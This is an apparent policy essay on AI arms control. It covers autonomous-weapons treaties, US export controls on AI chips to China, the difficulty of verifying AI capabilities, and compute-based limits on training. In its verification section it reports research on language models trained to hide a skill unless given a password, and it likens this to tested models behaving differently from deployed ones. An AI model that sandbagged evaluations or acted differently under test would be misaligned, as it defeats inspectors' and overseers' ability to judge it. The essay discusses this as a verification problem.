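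The treaty changed far more than its critics expected. Its members have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines, and legal trade in the weapon has almost ended. The United States, though not a member, largely followed the norm for two decades. Its forces are known to have used only one anti-personnel mine between 1991 and the end of the war in Afghanistan. But the countries outside the treaty did not disarm. The campaigners' annual Landmine Monitor has put Russia's stockpile at about 26 million mines, China's at around 5 million and America's at 3 million. Russia has laid mines across much of Ukraine since 2022, and in November 2024 Biden agreed to supply Ukraine with American ones.

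In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, announced that they were withdrawing from the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines. They had decided that it was no longer safe to give up a weapon that Russia was using on a huge scale. A treaty on autonomous weapons without Russia would put them in the same position, and Taiwan, Japan and South Korea would have similar worries about a treaty without China.

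Autonomous weapons are also harder to restrict than mines. By 1997 many generals considered anti-personnel mines dispensable, whereas armed forces now expect autonomy to matter more every year. Mines are easy to recognise, and their victims were visible in dozens of countries after the fighting ended. An autonomous drone can pass for a remotely piloted one, so it would be harder to prove that a government had used one or to shame it for doing so.

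A treaty outside the CCW would therefore do little to slow the United States and China directly, but it could restrict their suppliers and allies. A member country that makes sensors or drone engines might have to refuse to sell them for prohibited weapons. An American ally that joined would have to determine which weapons its forces could operate alongside. The treaty would also give courts, companies and later negotiators a definition of human control to use. These effects are worth having, but their size depends on who joins, and several of the countries that matter most are developing such weapons themselves.

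The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons, suggests a way to combine the two approaches. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it at a UN conference that required consensus. Its supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it a few days later by 154 votes to 3. Russia and China abstained. China joined in 2020, a year after Trump withdrew American support, so a power that abstains in the vote on a treaty may still join it later.

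Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could do the same in 2028, using the next two years in Geneva to prepare a text and moving it to New York if Russia or the United States blocks it. But two years of bargaining by consensus could leave them with a text hardly worth adopting, as nearly happened in September. They would be in a stronger position if they also kept their own draft, with the human check on targets restored, and told the other delegations early that they were prepared to put it to a vote.

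## Slowing a rival by restricting its chips

The United States can limit how much compute China buys without negotiating an agreement. Since October 2022, it has used export laws to restrict sales to Chinese companies of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. China never agreed to these limits and gets nothing in return, so whether they restrain the arms race or fuel it depends largely on how China reacts.

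### What the rules restrict

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which products need an export licence and who gets one. Its AI controls cover the processors that train and run models, and the high-bandwidth memory that supplies those processors with data. They also cover machines for making advanced chips, although the most important of these come from the Dutch company ASML and need a Dutch licence. In November 2026 BIS extended the controls to computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

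American export controls apply even to the chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over goods that foreign factories make with certain American technology or equipment, which practically every advanced chip factory needs.

BIS rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations it can perform per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 990 × 16, or about 15,800.

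### Closing one route after another

The October 2022 rule covered chips that combined high processing performance with fast links to other chips. Nvidia soon offered China the A800 and later the H800, which had slower links but could do AI calculations just as fast. In October 2023 BIS dropped link speed as a criterion and used performance density (processing performance relative to chip size) instead, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had about 15 per cent of the H100's processing performance but plenty of fast memory, which matters more for running models than for training them. In December 2024 BIS restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory and more types of chip-making equipment, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

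Chinese companies could also rent access to chips they could not buy. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, and data centres there sold computing time to customers in China, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Biden's last attempt at a general solution, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would have required licences worldwide, with terms that varied by group of countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and took a year and a half to replace it.

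National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out the terms of the replacement rule of 16 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP. That is the capacity of about 760 H100s, which would perform about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days at 40 per cent of their rated speed. This is less than a hundredth of what 100,000 H100s would do in the same time. A Chinese company could apparently stay below the threshold by renting from several unconnected data centres. The scattered capacity would help it serve users but would be much less useful for large training runs, in which chips have to exchange data constantly.

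The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The legal basis for this is uncertain. BIS now says renting these chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, but it had previously advised that selling computing time was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that BIS had supported a bill on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. The House has passed that bill, but it is not yet law.

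### Licensed sales of the H200

Washington closed some routes for chips to reach China but opened another in December 2025, when Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has the same processing performance as the H100, more than six times that of the H20. BIS wrote the policy into its rules in January 2026. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions: shipments to China could not exceed half of those to American customers, independent laboratories had to test the chips, and chips passing through the United States faced a 25 per cent tariff. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remained off limits.

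US officials seem to have hoped that limited sales of an older chip, Nvidia's H200, would slow China's move to domestic ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Beijing then restricted imports of the chip. By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, and several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. On Epoch AI's estimates, that many H200s would have increased the compute Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025 by more than half.

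Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed data-centre chips to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. At roughly $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips, so Nvidia had probably not booked most of the Hong Kong stock as sold. On 17 November the company said it had stopped shipping these chips to China, but gave no reason. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned on 12 November amid questions about his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, and the board has since reinstated him. US authorities are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company, over suspected diversion of Nvidia chips to China.

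### How far behind China is

China's own chip industry is still tiny compared with Nvidia, and Bessent told CNBC that Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times. Prices also suggest a shortage. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) in mainland China, about three times as much as a year earlier, CNA reports. Beijing's import restrictions contributed to the price rise, but they don't explain why ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that American rules allow, worth over $35 billion at list price, when they would probably have bought better chips if they could.

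Smuggling makes up part of the shortfall. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025 is about as large as the Hong Kong stockpile, but the range is too wide to tell whether enforcement is improving. On 1 December, Nvidia's Huang acknowledged to two congressional committees that some American AI chips had been diverted to China, after previously denying it. Representative Gregory Meeks, who attended, said Huang had not specifically mentioned Nvidia's chips, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026).

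Renting chips may have mattered more than smuggling them. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by between $44 billion and $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). That is about five times the annual rate of Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the autumn. Nvidia expects other customers to buy the chips, so the forecast is a better guide to Chinese demand than to Nvidia's losses.

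Chinese models are much closer to the frontier than Chinese chips. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that two Chinese models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

Neither figure isolates the effect of the controls, because nobody knows how large the gap would be if China could buy any chips it wanted. Chinese developers have trained models on chips from before the rules tightened, and some may have narrowed the gap by distilling American models, which takes far less compute than discovering the same methods. Epoch AI also compared open models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones, although many leading open models are Chinese. The institute's result covers only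 two models and one kind of task.

A rough calculation suggests how much these other factors matter. Since 2022 the United States has received about 7.2 times as much new AI compute as China, and world capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, growing by a factor of 7.2 takes

ln 7.2 / ln 3.3 ≈ 1.65 years,

or about 20 months. If models depended only on national compute, Chinese ones should be roughly that far behind, but the measured lags are four to seven months. The comparison is crude, because American data centres serve customers all over the world and several companies share them. Still, the controls have probably limited how much AI China can run more than how good its best models are. Fewer chips mean fewer users, fewer experiments and fewer agents working at once, and a benchmark score captures none of that. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek,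 said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on chips, not money.

### What a lead is good for

In The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026), Bessent calls the American laboratories' lead a "shield" against foreign AI. The lead could also give them time for extra testing, as Amodei's plan assumes. But each laboratory's closest competitor is usually another American company, perhaps only weeks behind, and the export rules don't require anybody to use the lead for testing. The controls make AI safer in this way only if American developers also agree, or are required, to slow down together.

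Supporters also expect pressure to make Beijing bargain. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that China needs to stop the spiral of new controls. She is probably right, but a government can want relief from controls without wanting to limit its own AI. China can also apply pressure. It suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and that suspension was due to expire in late November.

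Huang argues that the controls backfire, because they give Huawei a home market without American competition. Amodei replies that China is determined to build its own chips anyway, and that selling it American ones only helps it during the years this will take, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Beijing was subsidising its chipmakers heavily well before 2022, which supports Amodei. But the controls also gave Huawei customers, because Chinese internet companies had little reason to buy inferior domestic processors until they risked losing access to Nvidia's.

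Nvidia kept selling chips in China despite the US restrictions. Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot* (2025) describes Nvidia's Chinese business as collapsing because its share of the company's revenue fell from 26 per cent in 2021 to 13 per cent in 2024, but the same figures show sales rising from $7.1 billion to $17.1 billion. Nvidia was still a formidable competitor to Huawei in China for most of that time.

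The controls also add to the fear that drives the race. The November rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China's foreign ministry had already called it "economic coercion", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. BIS justified the rule partly on the grounds that advanced computing could disrupt military balances of power, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). A Chinese planner will read that as a plan to preserve American superiority. If Chinese developers behave like the participants in the experiment who took more risks when they fell behind, the controls could make an accident more likely even as they slow China down.

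A less familiar objection is that restricting chip sales makes China's computing power harder to monitor. As long as China buys chips that Nvidia designs and TSMC makes, foreign companies know roughly how many there are, and inspectors could start from their sales records. Outsiders know less about Huawei's production and less still about smuggled chips. The new limit on renting has a similar drawback, because outsiders can count chips more easily in a Malaysian data centre than in Inner Mongolia. Because Huawei's output is so small, this is mainly a worry about the next decade, but a treaty on compute might take that long.

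### Evidence that would settle the dispute

If the controls slow Chinese models, the lag should grow as China's older chips fall further behind, especially on work that needs the most compute. If Chinese developers stay a few months behind with a seventh of the compute, supporters of the controls will have to justify them by how much they limit China's use of AI. Counting the users and agents Chinese companies can serve would then be a better measure of the controls' effect than ranking models.

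If Huang is right, Chinese orders for domestic processors and subsidies for their makers should rise after each new restriction and ease when sales resume. The H200 policy came close to testing this. Washington relaxed its rules, but Beijing kept favouring domestic chips. This is evidence against Huang's argument, but it isn't conclusive, because Beijing may have expected the supply to stop again, as it did in November. A fair test would need sales that both governments expected to last.

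The effect on safety is easier to observe. Researchers could compare how long American developers test their models when Chinese developers are far behind and when they are close. If testing time depends only on the lead over the next American company, a lead over China isn't improving safety. To measure the effect on Chinese fears, researchers could check whether the PLA's requests for AI systems rise above their existing trend after new controls, although this is difficult because those documents have disappeared from the web.

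### Trading chips for restraint

The controls are already an informal part of the bargaining between the two governments. Trump suggested in November that the Commerce Department may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). He also told Fox News that the United States might allow sales of Blackwell chips in two or three years, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. He did not ask China to do anything about AI in return in either remark.

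Washington could trade chip export licences for a specific Chinese commitment, such as reporting AI incidents within hours or keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions. But China could abandon that commitment in a day, and Washington could not recall the chips, which would keep working for perhaps five years.

Delivering a fixed number of chips in instalments gives Beijing a reason to keep an agreement, but that reason disappears before the last delivery. Suppose Washington releases 600,000 chips in 12 quarterly lots of 50,000, and breaking the agreement would be worth as much to Beijing as 100,000 chips. After nine lots, 150,000 chips are still to come, so Beijing has a reason to keep its word. After eleven, only 50,000 remain, and it gains by cheating. A continuing supply of newer chips would give Beijing a reason to comply for longer, provided that it still wanted them.

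The possible concessions differ in how much Beijing would want them and how easily Washington could withdraw them:

| Concession | Value to Beijing in late 2026 | What Washington could take back |
|---|---|---|
| More H200s | Low. Beijing is keeping most of them out. | Future deliveries only. |
| Blackwell chips | Probably high. Buyers pay steep prices for smuggled ones. | Future deliveries only. |
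| Rented computing abroad | High for companies that relied on it until November. | Nearly everything, within a day. China would keep any models it had already trained. |
| Chip-making equipment | Very high. It would let China make its own chips. | Very little, although the machines need foreign parts and servicing. |

Rented computing looks like the best thing to offer China. Washington has just restricted it, but BIS decides on licences case by case, so it could approve a set amount of capacity for as long as China keeps to the agreement. Beijing would have to accept that its companies depended on computing the United States could cut off, which it has tried to avoid with the H200. It would probably want its own contribution to be something it could withdraw just as quickly, such as shipments of critical minerals.

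Congress may take the decision on chip exports away from the president. One pending bill would let it block licences for advanced chips, as it can block arms sales. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* supports such bills because they would stop a future president from bargaining the controls away. But they could also leave negotiators with nothing to offer. Congress could instead allow licences for rented computing on condition that China keeps a commitment on AI that Washington can check. A president could then use the concession to slow the race, but not to win unrelated trade gains such as soybean sales.

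## Why AI capabilities are hard to verify

Washington could check very few Chinese promises about AI today. Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. It has worked best for large, distinctive objects that take years to build. Most of the AI capabilities that armies want do not fit that description, although a big data centre comes close.

### What inspectors could count

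The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which Washington and Moscow signed in 1991, allowed each side 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads. Each side did much of the counting with satellites, which are among what diplomats call national technical means, a state's own ways of watching another from outside. Each government also agreed to make itself easier to watch, and had to open the roofs of its mobile-missile garages on request. The US Air Force chopped up old B-52 bombers and left the pieces in the Arizona desert for 90 days so that Russian satellites could photograph them.

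The New START treaty of 2010 lowered the limit to 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed each side 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the inspectors chose a missile, the hosts opened its nose and put a cover over each warhead, and the inspectors counted the covered shapes. They learned how many warheads the missile carried but almost nothing about how the warheads worked.

Paul Nitze, a veteran American negotiator, thought verification was good enough if it exposed any militarily significant violation in time to deny the violator the benefit. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) applies the same standard to AI. Whether a limit can meet this standard depends largely on breakout time, which is how long a party would need to gain the banned capability after abandoning the limit. Building hundreds of extra missiles takes years, so a few inspections a year were probably enough to verify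 missile limits.

Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor. Uppsala University (2026) concludes that verification requires mutual trust at a moment when both sides feel highly vulnerable, and that this moment has passed. But if the two governments had trusted each other, they would not have needed inspectors to count covered warheads. Verification also required something inspectors could count without learning much else, and AI has few features that can be counted this way.

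### Why software is different

Inspectors can confirm that a missile has been destroyed by watching a crew cut it up. Governments have declared 97 production sites under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and inspectors have confirmed the destruction of most of them, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Watching someone delete an AI model proves much less, because an identical copy may exist elsewhere. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a drive smaller than a phone and takes about 17 minutes to copy at a gigabyte per second.

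Inspectors have struggled to find even undeclared buildings. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recounts that early nuclear safeguards concentrated on declared plants and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. In each case, someone discovered the programme or the government abandoned it before the country built a nuclear weapon. A hidden copy of an AI model is already finished, so inspectors have no comparable period in which to find it before it can be used.

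The only difference between a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one may be a software update, which a mechanic could load the night after an inspection. Breakout time is then a few minutes per drone, and no schedule of inspections could meet Nitze's standard of detecting a violation in time to respond effectively.

Civilian and military AI models share code and chips. An inspector who finds a commercial language model on an army's computers learns very little about how the army uses it, since the same model can write supply orders or propose targets. The fine-tuning, instructions and connected systems make the model military, and the owner can remove all three before the inspector arrives.

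Testing an AI model isn't enough to verify its capabilities, because the model may be able to do things it didn't do in the test. Suppose a model can break into a certain kind of network in 1 per cent of attempts. If inspectors let it try 100 times, there is a 37 per cent chance that they see no successes (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). An attacker who runs it 1,000 times can expect ten successes.

A developer can also train a model to hide a skill. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained language models to do badly at a task unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good examples often restored the skill. Inspectors could do the same, but they would need access to the model's weights, which the owner most wants to protect.

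Finally, the model that inspectors test may not be the one in service. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution mainly during them. American researchers exposed this by measuring exhaust on the road, but foreign inspectors can't similarly measure how a weapon behaves in battle.

Inspecting a model's internal workings would avoid some of these problems if inspectors could interpret what they found. Interpretability research tries to break a neural network down into parts and concepts that people can understand, but Fujimoto and Benz consider it too immature to play the role in verifying AI that neutron measurements played in verifying missiles.

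### The price of letting inspectors in

Inspectors could overcome many of these difficulties if they could go anywhere and copy anything. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why governments refuse such access. Monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. Sometimes no level of access satisfies both conditions.

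A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose cheating is worth 4 to a state if nobody notices and costs it 6 if somebody does. If the probability of detection is d, the state will comply as long as

6d > 4(1 − d), which means d > 0.4.

Suppose also that the agreement is worth 3 to the inspecting state, and that every 10 percentage points of detection give it secrets worth 1. Once detection exceeds 30 per cent, the inspecting state gains more by using the secrets than by keeping the agreement. The other state knows this and won't allow that much access, so there is no deal. If better instruments halved the value of the secrets, the ceiling would rise to 60 per cent, and any level between 40 and 60 per cent would allow a deal.

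In this theory, if inspections revealed only whether each side was complying, two governments could always find an acceptable agreement, however tempting it was to cheat, because they could inspect as much as they needed to. The other information that inspections reveal is therefore a bigger obstacle to agreement than mistrust.

Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction left by the late 1990s, yet Saddam Hussein obstructed UN inspectors. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to his fear of being overthrown. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, and the office that had concealed the weapons programmes also organised his personal security. Many officials in Washington took his obstruction as proof that he still had such weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

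In the early 1930s, France wanted inspections to verify limits on armies and air forces. Britain had a reason to keep inspectors out: the Admiralty feared they would reveal how far British stocks had run down. An ally that saw the shortages might stop relying on British protection.

When negotiating the 1987 missile treaty, the United States first demanded inspections anywhere and at any time, then realised it could not tolerate Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. The two sides settled for less access and for sensors that could identify a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the design of permitted ones. Moscow had meanwhile concluded that inspections would embarrass its generals more than they would weaken its forces.

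AI makes the trade-off worse in one respect, because anyone who copies a model's weights has the model, whereas a Soviet inspector could study an American missile but couldn't take it home. Targeting software is almost as sensitive, because an enemy who has read it can design decoys to fool it.

Daley (2026) adds in *Proving the Negative* that AI makes inspection data more revealing. Software that finds signs of a banned training run can also work out a laboratory's schedule or a country's reserves of computing power from the same records. A government that releases records has to consider what its rival's future models might extract from them. If it restricts access for this reason, doubts about its compliance grow, and opponents of the agreement in the rival country demand stricter inspections.

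Technical evidence doesn't determine when those demands should stop. In 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and Washington asked for seven. According to Daley, both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspectors.

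Coe and Vaynman's theory fits a US-Chinese agreement on military AI quite well. They expect open societies to be easier to monitor from outside, and the Soviet Union resisted inspections partly because it had more to hide. China would probably resist them too. But the theory concerns governments that would both want an agreement if they could monitor it. In Geneva in November, the United States and Russia objected to a commitment to binding rules, and even perfect monitoring would not have changed the result.

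### When civilian and military versions look alike

Daley also draws on Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's 2023 theory of dual-use technology. It classifies technologies by whether outsiders can tell military from civilian versions, and by how widely armies and the economy use them. If the versions look alike, inspectors need a close view, and if the technology is also widely used, that view exposes many unrelated secrets. Technologies with both properties fall into what Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone" for arms control.

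They tested this on 24 technologies. Cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and, from about 1970, satellites fell in the dead zone. Of these, only biotechnology was covered by a general arms control agreement, which has no inspections. Nuclear technology also has civilian and military versions that are hard to tell apart, but it sits in a few isolated plants, so inspectors can visit an enrichment plant without learning much about unrelated military equipment such as tanks.

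A technology can move into or out of the dead zone. In 1964, talks on freezing missile numbers failed partly because Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted to inspect both. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in silos and the space rockets had grown much larger. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this mainly to the visible difference between the rockets, while Coe and Vaynman emphasise better satellites. Both probably helped, since better satellite images would be of little use if the missiles and space rockets looked the same.

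Military AI appears to be getting harder for inspectors to distinguish from civilian AI, because armies increasingly adapt commercial models and buy commercial drones. Large training clusters are a partial exception, because the buildings, at least, are hard to hide.

The theory is a better guide to which limits will be difficult than to which are impossible. It is based on two dozen technologies, only five of them in the dead zone, and governments had little interest in banning some of these, such as military lorries. Negotiators can also avoid the problem by limiting something more visible, such as all small armed drones. Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what states do with AI instead of what they possess, but violations would then come to light only after the damage was done.

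### Six hundred targets in eight hours

A rule on human control is hard to verify because the behaviour it regulates is partly mental. Suppose an officer approves or rejects 600 software-proposed targets in an eight-hour shift. Without a break, she has 48 seconds for each, which is perhaps enough to confirm that a picture shows an air-defence launcher but hardly enough to find out who lives next door.

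The officer would satisfy Bessent's version of the Shenzhen understanding, since she is involved in all 600 decisions. Her signature might also satisfy the principle that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, which SIPRI says the CCW's experts agree on. Neither formula distinguishes an officer who thinks about each target from one who only presses a button.

Outsiders have little chance of determining how carefully people review the targets an AI system proposes. In 2024 an Israeli intelligence officer told +972 Magazine that he had usually spent about 20 seconds on each target proposed by a system called Lavender. The army replied that its analysts examined targets independently. Readers could not tell which account was more accurate, and a foreign government might not have known much more.

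Even complete statistics could mislead an inspector. Suppose 30 of the 600 proposals, or 5 per cent, are wrong. A careful officer rejects those 30. A careless officer rejects 30 at random because she has heard that inspectors suspect officers who approve everything. On average, only 1.5 of her rejections are correct and she approves 28.5 wrong targets, yet her record shows the same 600 decisions and 30 rejections as the careful officer's.

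An army could look for careless officers by mixing in false targets, much as airports insert pictures of imaginary weapons into baggage scans. An officer who normally catches 80 per cent of the false targets would miss ten in a row only about once in ten million times (0.2^10). This is a good way for an army to test its own staff, but it is less useful to a rival, who would need to know that the officers had no warning and that the false targets weren't too easy.

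A limit on workload would be cruder but easier to check. If every decision had to take at least five minutes, one officer could handle at most 96 targets in an eight-hour shift, and 600 targets would require seven officers. An inspector could compare the number of officers with the number of strikes, though spending five minutes on a decision doesn't guarantee good judgement. The limit would hamper armies most in fast-moving battles, which is also where they most want the software.

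### What the proposed remedies would prove

Verification is difficult for any military software, but several methods could help, according to *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Mittelsteadt describes some of them in detail, using the example of a drone that must not fire without human approval. He would divide the drone into parts that inspectors may examine and parts that stay secret, which could include the fuel system and the operating system. Inspectors would assume that AI might control anything in the secret parts, and would examine only the weapons release and the "checkpoint" in front of it, a small program that determines which commands get through.

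If the checkpoint accepted a command to fire only from a human operator's channel, inspectors could conclude that AI elsewhere on the drone was unable to fire. They would need to read only a short program, not the whole system. Most existing drones lack this separation, so armies would have to design it into new ones. The check also wouldn't reveal whether a person or a computer on the ground had sent the command through the operator's channel.

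Inspectors could instead look for specialised AI chips near the weapons controls. This would be quicker and reveal less code, but ordinary processors can also run AI, especially the modest kind that a small drone needs. Mittelsteadt recommends this method only as an initial check.

He proposes taking a fingerprint of the software to find out whether somebody has changed it since the inspection. A cryptographic hash function turns any file, even the whole Book of Genesis, into a short string of, for example, 64 characters. The same file always produces the same string, the smallest change produces a completely different one, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the string. An inspector could therefore keep the fingerprint of the approved software without taking away any secrets.

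A matching fingerprint proves that the file is the one the inspector approved, provided that the computer calculating it can be trusted. A drone with hidden software could report the right fingerprint while running another program. A mismatch proves only that something has changed, because fixing a harmless bug alters the fingerprint as thoroughly as adding a new targeting mode. Armies at war also update their drones' software constantly.

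Mittelsteadt's most ambitious idea is to attach a sensor that measures the faint electromagnetic signals a drone's computer gives off as it works. The sensor would learn the normal pattern and raise an alarm if it changed. In an experiment funded by the Pentagon's research agency, this technique detected hostile software more than 99 per cent of the time. But ageing circuits and nearby radar also change the signals, and few commanders would accept a rival's sensor on a drone they were using in combat.

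The same kind of fingerprint could protect a log of targeting decisions. Each entry would record what the officer saw, for how long, and what she decided. At the end of each day, the army would send its rival a fingerprint of the whole log, which would reveal nothing about the log's contents. If a strike later led to a dispute, the army could disclose the relevant entries, along with enough fingerprints of the others to show that the disclosed entries were in the original log and had not been invented or altered afterwards.

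Such a log would be most useful after an incident that both sides know about. If a drone hit a ship at 14.05 and the log had no entry for that time, the missing entry would be evidence. But the army could leave out any strike that its rival never noticed. Even a complete and authentic log can't show whether the officer was thinking during her 48 seconds.

Wreckage gives investigators evidence that the weapon's owner doesn't control. Ukraine's military intelligence reported in 2025 that it had found an Nvidia computer in a Russian drone, which suggested that the drone could recognise targets on its own but did not prove that it had done so on that flight. If the memory survives, investigators can compare the software with the approved fingerprint and perhaps recover the last commands. A drone that explodes on its target leaves much less evidence, and an army can program a drone to erase its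 memory.

These methods could be ready sooner if the two governments tested them together before negotiating a treaty. Daley's model for this is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later became part of the verification system for the nuclear test ban. He wants much shorter cycles for AI, with each test measuring what a method detects, how fast it works and what else it reveals. American and Chinese engineers could start with a commercial drone that neither army uses. One team would secretly change the drone's software, and the other would try to find the change. Both governments would learn which promises they could check, although the test wouldn't show whether either army was complying.

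Information leaks during inspections remain the weakest point of verification. Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but that work did not test a full system against a hostile government. Researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, who call themselves cautious optimists about AI verification, would be surprised if tools developed by industry met the security standards that states demand in arms control.

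### A ban that nobody could check

Negotiators can agree to a limit they can't verify, as they did in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The convention prohibits governments from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A government that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its bioweapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that officially developed vaccines and other civilian products. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible. The West learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat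 institute, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted the violation in 1992.

The ban on biological weapons did not reassure the Soviet Union, which was secretly violating it. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he had believed the United States also had a secret programme. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he toured the American sites and found that the weapons work had ended long before.

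Still, the convention was of some use. It made Pasechnik's account evidence of a broken promise, which helped London and Washington press Moscow for access to its laboratories. No government today openly claims a right to have biological weapons, but it is hard to say how much of this is due to the convention, because many generals considered the weapons unreliable anyway.

Governments later tried to add inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would miss cheats while exposing biodefence work and company secrets. Daley notes that disputes over export controls also contributed to the failure. The political disputes were harder to settle because the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons.

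An unverified promise of human control over military AI would probably work much the same way. It would give an officer who saw a violation something definite to report. This would constrain the United States more than China, because an American officer can go to Congress or a newspaper. But it would do little to give either government the confidence in its rival that mutual restraint requires.

A promise that is hard to verify is safest if a country loses little by being the only one to keep it. President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for Moscow because nuclear weapons already deterred an attack. Washington could likewise keep software out of nuclear launch decisions whatever Beijing did. But if only one army kept a rule that a person must approve every drone strike, it would strike more slowly than its rival.

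## Verifying limits on AI training through computing power

A limit on the compute used to train a single model would be easier to check than a rule about drone strikes, because a large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, concluded that governments could not yet verify rules on computing in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. They expected only limited verification of AI-enabled weapons even then.

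### Why chips are the part to watch

Training a model takes data, algorithms and chips. Anyone who has the data and algorithms can copy them, but making a leading chip requires equipment and components from a handful of companies. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that the industry relies on TSMC, on only three makers of high-bandwidth memory, and on ASML, the only maker of the lithography machines for the most advanced chips. Large numbers of chips also need a lot of electricity and cooling, which makes them hard to hide.

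Suppose a treaty banned training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and a government wanted to complete such a run within 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. An H100-class chip does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so the government would need

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 7,776,000) ≈ 32,000 chips.

At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment, these would draw about 45 megawatts (MW). In September 2026, Epoch AI put the largest operating site, Colossus 2, at about 946 MW, or 21 times as much. Even Huawei's much smaller data centre at Horinger could probably support the run.

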